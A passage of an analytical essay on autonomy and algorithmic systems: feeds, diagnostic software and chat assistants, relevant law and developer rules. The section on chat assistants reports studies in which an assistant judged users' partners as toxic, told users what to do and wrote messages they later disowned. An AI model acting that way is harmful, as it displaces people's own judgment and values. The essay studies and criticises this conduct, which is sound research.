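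| Killmister | High on all four dimensions | The same | The same |
| Rubel and colleagues | Procedurally and substantively independent | The same, unless she would reject the value on learning its history | Doubtful if the advertisements misled her or she would reject the value on learning its history |
| Laitinen and Sahlgren | All parts present | Doubtful if the feed counts as manipulating her | Respect from others missing if the company manipulated her |

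Even version A could look worse if the club members mocked Mara until she joined. Killmister's profile would not change, because her commitments fit together equally well however she acquired them.

A critic might say that hybrid accounts only relabel the dispute. Christman and Oshana disagreed about whether a nun who freely vowed obedience is autonomous. Mackenzie can say that the nun is high on self-governance and low on self-determination, but a court that had to decide whether her vow was autonomous would still need to decide which dimension matters more.

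Mackenzie's defenders can reply that this is progress, because it shows where the disagreement lies. Christman and Oshana may accept the same profile of the nun and differ only about how much it matters for a particular purpose. A profile also shows what kind of help someone needs, which a bare verdict that she is not autonomous would not. A woman who lacks opportunities needs a job or a school place, while one who has them but distrusts herself may need people who take her seriously.

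The reply is convincing about the nun, because people can agree on her scores and argue about the weights. In Mara's case they can't agree on the scores, because most of the differences between the columns depend on whether someone manipulated her or on how she would react to learning her history. We can classify these questions under self-determination or self-governance, but we still have to answer them using the definitions and tests that hybrid accounts borrowed from other accounts.

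## What the accounts imply for people who use algorithmic systems

People have to decide how to use video feeds and chat assistants, and engineers have to decide how to build them, before philosophers agree on what autonomy is. The accounts lead to different advice because they depend on different facts. The table compares three situations: Mara watching her video feed, a doctor named Nadia whose hospital gives her software that suggests diagnoses, and a man named Tom asking a chat assistant whether to leave his partner.

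| Situation | Account | What it would measure | What would count as a failure | What it would change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara's feed | Individualist | Whether she still accepts her new value after learning how the feed chose her clips | She disowns the value | Disclosure, ranking controls, a record of what she used to watch |
| Mara's feed | Skills and answerability | How she responds to serious criticism of the value | She can't answer it, or can't take it seriously | More contact with people who don't use the feed |
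| Mara's feed | Social conditions | What she would lose by leaving, and who decides how the feed ranks clips | The company can end her livelihood without explanation | Notice, appeals, an audience she can take elsewhere |
| Nadia's software | Individualist | Whether her standards drift towards the software's | They drift in a way she would reject | Pauses for reflection, a note of her own view before she sees the suggestion |
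| Nadia's software | Skills and answerability | How well she diagnoses alone, and when she overrides the software | She can't work without it, or no longer trusts herself to | Regular practice without it |
| Nadia's software | Social conditions | What happens to her when she overrides it | She risks her job by disagreeing reasonably | Protection for dissent, a say in what the hospital buys |
| Tom's assistant | Individualist | Whether he decides by his own values | He later feels that the decision wasn't his | Questions about what he values before any advice |
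| Tom's assistant | Skills and answerability | Whether he can explain the decision himself | He can only repeat the assistant's verdict | Objections, and other people to talk to |
| Tom's assistant | Social conditions | Whether he could afford to leave, and who else could advise him | He has nobody else to ask | Affordable counselling and housing |

Hybrid accounts would use every row and then have to say which rows matter most for the purpose at hand.

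### Feeds: disclosure, controls and a way out

On an individualist account, Mara should know how her feed works. Mbioh (2025), in *Beyond possessive agency*, gives a simplified version of TikTok's ranking formula, which became public through a New York Times investigation:

Score = (P_like × V_like) + (P_comment × V_comment) + (E_playtime × V_playtime) + (P_play × V_play)

Each P is the predicted probability that Mara will like, comment on or play a video, and E_playtime is a measure of how long she watches. Each V is the weight the company's system gives that behaviour. The videos with the highest scores go into her feed. Mara could learn from the formula that the feed favours whatever keeps her watching, and that no term measures whether a clip fits her values. She couldn't learn why a particular clip scored highly, because the predictions come from a neural network trained on billions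 of interactions.

Mara also probably wouldn't read the disclosure. *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology*, another chapter of Rubel, Castro and Pham's (2021) book on algorithmic systems, cites a study in which only one or two of every thousand people shopping for software opened the licence agreement. In 2014 Europol offered free Wi-Fi to anyone who agreed to hand over their first-born child for eternity, and six people signed. A Guardian journalist who resolved to read all the terms for the services he used read 146,000 words in a week. A short notice at the right moment would work better than a contract, but Mara would still have to work out what the information meant for her.

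Ranking controls require less of a user, but they may not undo the influence the algorithm has already had. In the experiment on X described earlier, users who turned off the algorithm kept following the accounts it had led them to.

Reviewing how she has changed could help Mara notice the influence, but it may also make the problem worse. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on AI and the self, notes that fitness and mood trackers were supposed to help people know themselves but often made them anxious and self-critical. Mara already judges her days by a number, so a chart of how her interest in fitness has grown may not help her.

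An individual user also can't control what a feed does to everyone else. Mara could adjust all her settings and still live among people whom the feed had made angrier. According to Rubel and colleagues, YouTube's recommendations accounted for almost three-quarters of viewing time by the company's own analysis. In 2012 the company switched from optimising for clicks, which had rewarded misleading titles, to optimising for watch time. This helped makers of conspiracy videos, because their videos hold people's attention.

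Uber shows why accounts of social conditions also consider what people lose by leaving. By default, its app reminded drivers of their earnings goals and offered them the next passenger before they had dropped off the last one. Rubel and colleagues see little wrong with this, since a driver who wants to earn a certain amount in a shift may welcome it. They object to a scheme that gave drivers higher pay if they had completed enough rides the week before, with tiers from bronze to platinum. One driver described drinking coffee after coffee and doing 94 rides in about three days, after which he was "always chasing platinum". Rubel and colleagues think the scheme puts drivers in an emotional state that alienates them from their basic values.

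That diagnosis is individualist, and it doesn't fit every driver. A driver who enjoys the chase and is proud of his platinum status isn't alienated from it. Rubel and colleagues note that Duolingo, a language-learning app, uses similar techniques, including a cartoon bird that weeps when users stay away, and that hardly anyone minds. They think such techniques are more troubling at work, where people may take dangerous risks to protect their income. Oshana's account explains why, since a driver who ignores the tiers may not make his rent, while a learner loses nothing by ignoring the bird.

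Their policy proposals also draw on more than one account. They support regulating loot boxes, video game purchases with a randomised reward, because these work much like slot machines. Belgium and the Netherlands had already banned them when the book appeared. For contracts, they recommend a test by the legal scholars Robin Kar and Margaret Radin. A court imagines the parties speaking the whole text to each other face to face and asks whether it would still belong to a cooperative conversation. Both measures protect a person's own judgment. For toxic feeds, they suggest that companies may have to stop basing their business on maximising engagement, a change that users could not bring about by reflecting more carefully.

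### Decision support: skills and values at work

Nadia's software could reduce her local autonomy as a doctor. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) argues that such systems can affect professionals' competence and the authenticity of their values at work.

On these accounts, the immediate threat to competence comes from a lack of warning signs. Nadia, a radiologist, can see when a patient fails to hold still or hold their breath during a scan, and she knows the image will be unreliable. Software that suggests diagnoses usually gives no such sign when a case is of a kind missing from its training data. She then has to decide how far to trust it from its general record, which doesn't show which suggestions to doubt. She may follow it when it is wrong or ignore it when it is right, and either way her decisions serve her patients less well than she intends.

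Over a longer period, she may lose the ability to do without it. Buijsman and colleagues review studies in which financial professionals reported knowing less about their customers as they relied more on AI, and doctors became less confident in their own diagnoses. In another study, students used an AI tool while reviewing one another's work. When the researchers removed it, the students' comments became shorter and more generic. Buijsman and colleagues point out that this isn't quite evidence of lost skill, since the study didn't follow anyone for long. The students may never have acquired the skill.

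The evidence on values is less direct. In a 2023 study by Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute, people classified medical images with help from a biased AI system. They repeated its errors, and after the system was gone they still made more errors than an unassisted group. In the same year, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had people write about whether social media is good for society, using a writing assistant that favoured one side. Both the posts and the opinions people gave afterwards leaned towards the assistant's view. Only 10 percent noticed the bias when the assistant agreed with them, and 30 percent when it didn't.

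Buijsman and colleagues infer that professionals may gradually absorb values from their software without knowing it. These studies make that plausible, but the first measured mistakes about images and the second opinions on one question. Neither followed people long enough to tell whether the influence changed the standards by which they judge themselves.

They also propose that a shift in someone's values can be authentic only if she could in principle become aware of it, since otherwise she can't judge whether it fits her deepest commitments. It is unclear what "in principle" requires. If it is enough that a researcher could show her the shift, nearly every shift meets the condition. But many harmless changes fail if she must be able to notice them easily herself. For example, a man might become more patient over ten years of raising children and realise it only after others do.

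The practical proposals mostly follow the accounts based on skills. A hospital could have the software warn Nadia when a patient is unlike those in its training data. The hospital could also ask her to diagnose some patients regularly without help, as pilots practise flying by hand. Buijsman and colleagues especially favour giving people and software separate tasks, because people are bad at supervising a system that rarely fails. In one study, the quality of consultants' problem-solving fell by 23 percent when a language model wrote the first draft. By contrast, in a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, an AI system replaced one of the usual two radiologists and worked independently of the other. This saved work and found more cancers, and the remaining radiologist kept practising her skill.

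For values, they propose "positive friction", design that slows people down enough to reflect. This proposal is closer to the individualist accounts. They acknowledge that researchers don't yet know how well friction or the warnings work.

None of this would help Nadia if she risked serious penalties for disagreeing. Buijsman and colleagues describe NarxCare, an American system that predicts whether a patient who requests opioids may be addicted. It has counted painkillers that people bought for their pets. Doctors who prescribe more than it advises may be labelled overprescribers, and they risk losing their licences or being prosecuted. A doctor in that position could understand the software perfectly, have excellent judgment and still do what it recommends, so someone would have to change the penalties to protect her autonomy.

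### Chat assistants: what users hand over

Much of what is known about people like Tom comes from Anthropic, which sells the chat assistant Claude. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. They consider a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that his beliefs about reality are inaccurate, his value judgments aren't authentic to his values, or his actions don't fit his values. They take values to be deep guiding principles rather than passing preferences.

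The definition is individualist, but a transcript seldom reveals what someone's own values are, so the researchers couldn't apply it directly and measured the potential for disempowerment instead. For value judgments, they rated how far the user handed moral questions over to Claude. A conversation counted as no risk if Claude helped someone clarify his values and offered several perspectives, moderate risk if he regularly asked Claude whether he was a good person, and severe risk if he trusted only Claude's ethical guidance. In effect, they replaced a question about authenticity with one about whether people were still using their own judgment, which is closer to what Meyers and Westlund care about.

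One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations and a more capable one rated the rest, so that nobody had to read private messages. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. Severe potential for distorted value judgments or actions was rarer, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential for one of these distortions, compared with under 1 percent of those about software development.

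In the worrying conversations about values, Claude typically judged people's characters or told users what to do. It called partners toxic or narcissistic and told users they deserved better. The users had nearly always asked for these judgments, and they rarely pushed back. Some people had Claude write their messages to partners and relatives, sent them as written, and came back upset, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found signs of such misaligned actions in 0.018 percent of conversations, and signs of people adopting distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent. They found no case in this sample in which a user had clearly made a value judgment that wasn't their own.

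That last result shows very little because, as the researchers explain, they could detect a distorted value judgment only if the user recognised it and mentioned it in the same conversation. Someone whose values had changed completely, like Bob the conspiracy theorist, would have no regrets to report.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of approving ratings than average. But approval was well below average where users showed signs of having acted or judged against their values. Many people therefore approve of advice while they are receiving it and disapprove once they see the results, which is a good reason not to treat a thumbs-up as endorsement on reflection. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment also became more common in this sample between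 late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell whether the cause was new models, more trusting users or a change in who gave ratings.

The ratings call for some caution. Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but there were only four levels, so a "moderate" that a person would have called "mild" counted as agreement. The scale also reflects a particular ideal. Sharma and colleagues, citing the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, hold that people must discover their values for themselves. A man who asks a religious teacher how to treat his wife and follows the advice would resemble their risky users, although many communities would call him wise. They accept that deference isn't always harmful, but their measure can't easily distinguish harmful deference from harmless deference.

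In its summary of the study, Anthropic describes AI's influence on such matters as helpful in the vast majority of cases, but the study didn't set out to test this. In another post, Anthropic concedes that laboratories often design their analyses around their own questions, and reports a pilot in which three outside institutions designed and ran their own studies of how people use Claude.

Buijsman and colleagues describe a 2024 study that also found dependence in some users of Replika, a companion chatbot. These users said they couldn't go for a walk without it or used it in place of other people. Buijsman and colleagues also cite 2025 research suggesting that people who use AI tools lose some capacity for critical thinking. In their reading of the literature, mental health chatbots relieve acute distress, but their effect on long-term well-being is much less clear. A lonely person might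 reasonably accept some dependence in exchange for relief, so measuring dependence alone wouldn't show whether he had lost autonomy or found help he wanted.

### Where the recommendations conflict

Some of these recommendations work against each other, so a designer can't simply adopt them all. Buijsman and colleagues want systems to adapt to each user's values, partly because language models tend to reflect Western values and users elsewhere may absorb them. An assistant that adapted to Tom's values would be less likely to replace them, but it would also be less likely to raise an objection he hadn't thought of, which Westlund's account implies it should do. If he believed that men shouldn't discuss their feelings, a well-adapted assistant might help him leave his partner without talking to her first. But if an assistant challenged everyone, users in India might find that most of its objections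 reflected American values.

People may not want to be good at every skill they could practise. Sharma and colleagues don't count every loss of skill as disempowering, giving the example of people who rely on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars. Tom may want to handle his own relationship but not want to learn to write a formal letter to his landlord. Demanding independence can even be disrespectful. Van de Poel, Abou Eddahab-Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Design for Human Autonomy*, cite Janna van Grunsven and Sabine Roeser's criticism that designers often build technology to make disabled people live as much like others as possible, even though disabled people may have their own ways of running their lives.

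Individual controls can also get in the way of collective ones. A company that gives Mara twenty settings can blame her for whatever she fails to switch off. If the most critical users leave the feed, fewer people remain to demand changes to it. But a law against endless feeds would take away something that many users endorse on reflection, and an individualist would ask why their endorsement shouldn't count. The defenders of social conditions could answer that users have never had a decent alternative to compare these feeds with. That may be true, but people who want to override someone's preferences usually make the same argument.

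Van de Poel and colleagues list four ways to deal with such conflicts. Designers can look for the best overall balance, set a minimum for each value, reinterpret the values so that they no longer clash, or invent something that avoids the conflict. For Tom, a designer might have the assistant ask whether he wants an opinion or help thinking. This respects his preference about how others influence him and takes him a few seconds, but it wouldn't protect someone who always chose the opinion. The designer should probably have the assistant skip the question in an emergency. Sharma and colleagues estimate that about one conversation in 300 shows severe vulnerability, and think someone in acute danger needs help with safety before help with autonomy.

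### The account behind current rules

European law mostly follows the individualist accounts. The General Data Protection Regulation relies heavily on consent and gives people rights to withdraw it or have their data erased. The Digital Services Act obliges large platforms to offer a feed that isn't personalised and forbids deceptive designs that make it hard to cancel a service. Britain's Online Safety Act requires some platforms to let users filter out types of content. These laws are all written as if people know what they want and need information or a setting to get it.

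Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act goes further and bans some forms of manipulation. It covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. To fall under the ban, the technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they distort behaviour with similarly harmful results.

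These provisions combine several accounts. The reference to techniques rests on the same idea as Susser and colleagues' definition, the condition about informed decisions concerns competence, and "wouldn't otherwise have taken" introduces a baseline. None of the accounts includes the requirement of significant harm, which keeps the ban narrow. According to the Act's recitals, manipulative techniques subvert people's autonomy, so a court that used the recitals to define manipulation would first need to define autonomy.

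The ban would probably not protect Mara, even in version C. The supplement company approached her because she felt insecure, but feeling insecure on a particular day is neither a disability nor an economic situation, so paragraph (b) doesn't clearly apply. Under paragraph (a), a lawyer would have to identify a decision that harmed her significantly, and buying supplements and going running may not qualify. The article concerns distorted behaviour, and if an influence changes what someone values and she then acts accordingly, it is hard to say which of her decisions it distorted.

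The feed in version B is a harder case. The words "or the effect" mean that nobody need have aimed to distort Mara's behaviour, and under the recitals a company need not intend the harm. But paragraph (a) still requires a subliminal, deceptive or purposefully manipulative technique. Someone would have to argue that ranking clips by predicted watch time is one, and whether it is depends on which definition of manipulation is used.

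Developers also publish documents on how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and to treat any influence it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. The constitution accepts reliance that the user would endorse on reflection, so Claude can write code for someone without teaching them to program. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models not to flatter users, and to support users' ties with other people rather than replace them. Anthropic's rule on disclosure resembles the view that manipulation is hidden influence, and its rule on reliance is close to Frankfurt's test. OpenAI's rule about other people is closer to the relational accounts.

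Such instructions don't guarantee how a model will behave. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the preference models that Anthropic uses in training to score answers by how much people would probably like them. This one had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 artificial prompts designed to get an assistant to take over someone's judgment, choosing the answers it scored highest didn't much change how common disempowering answers were. The prompts weren't typical of real use, but the result suggests that a developer who wants to protect users' judgment has to train for it specifically.

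Mbioh thinks the laws have a more basic flaw. He argues that they all treat agency as something inside the user, who uses the platform as a tool. He draws on the feminist philosopher Karen Barad, who holds that agency arises within relations rather than existing in separate individuals beforehand. On his account, a recommendation system tests different clips on its users, learns from everyone's reactions, and becomes so good at predicting their behavior that predicting it can no longer be distinguished from guiding it. Mara's next choice then belongs wholly to neither her nor the feed. He thinks special protection for children reflects the same error, because it implies that adults can look after themselves. He also doubts that disclosure would help, because there is no fixed rule to disclose and relying on disclosure would again treat the problem as one inside the user's head.

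His criticism explains why the law offers Mara so little. It also fits people in trouble, who are his main concern. For example, a man wondering whether to stop taking his antidepressants could be led by his feed to a psychiatrist or to someone selling herbs. But Mbioh overstates the power of feeds. He calls the gap between predicted and actual behaviour negligible, yet people often skip recommended clips, and a system can predict what someone will watch tonight without having formed that person's values. He is also a little unfair to the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess the risks that arise from the design of their recommendation systems, and so treats those systems as more than neutral tools.

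A lawyer might object that Mbioh's theory would make the law uncertain. People need to know in advance what the law forbids, and courts need to know whom to hold responsible. If agency arises between Mara and her feed, the company could argue that the harm did too, and that it was no more to blame than she was. A judge would also have trouble deciding whether she had validly consented to anything. Mbioh says he has no definitive answers, and he doesn't propose a rule that a court could apply.

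The objection is a good reason not to rewrite the legal idea of a person, but it doesn't rule out relational rules. Employment law has long regulated an unequal relationship without denying that workers make their own decisions. It gives them notice periods and protection from unfair dismissal, and employers can find out what these require. Legislators could similarly give people who earn their living through a feed a right to notice, reasons and an appeal when the ranking changes. Such rules would deal with the company's power over Mara once she is a trainer, but would do much less about the clips that made her want a lean body, because nobody has yet described that wrong precisely enough to forbid it.

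### Questions to ask now

A user or designer could answer each of these questions this week, without better laws or a better theory, though each question leaves something out.

- Would the user still accept this value if she knew how the system had encouraged it? This is Christman's test. She will answer it using values that the system may have helped to form, so it works best if she writes down what she cares about before she starts using a new system and looks again after a few months.
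- Can she still do the task alone, and when did she last try? Accounts based on skills recommend asking this. A doctor who diagnoses brilliantly without her software may nevertheless have absorbed its view of which patients deserve attention.
- Who disagrees with her about this, and where do they get their information? Westlund's account makes disagreement valuable. The question can't tell her which critics are right, and her critics may use the same assistant as she does.
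- What would she lose by stopping? Oshana's account directs attention to income, contacts and access to services. Someone who could leave a feed tomorrow at no cost may still have values that a manipulator gave her.
- Did the designer choose this feature because it shows people reasons, or only because it works? This comes from Klenk's definition of manipulation. It requires honesty from the designer, as well as a view about what counts as a reason, and it misses harm that a well-meaning designer causes by accident.
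- How do users' stated values differ after several months with this design and with a plainer one? A company that already runs experiments on watch time could run this one too, with its users' consent. The comparison would measure how far the design moved people on average, but not whether they moved in a bad direction.
- Which decisions should people control in this setting, and has anyone asked them? Van de Poel and colleagues recommend that designers discuss such expectations separately for each context, since a driver, a patient and a social media user need different kinds of control. This suits the hybrid accounts. The people whom designers consult will often be existing users, who may have learned from the product how much control to expect.
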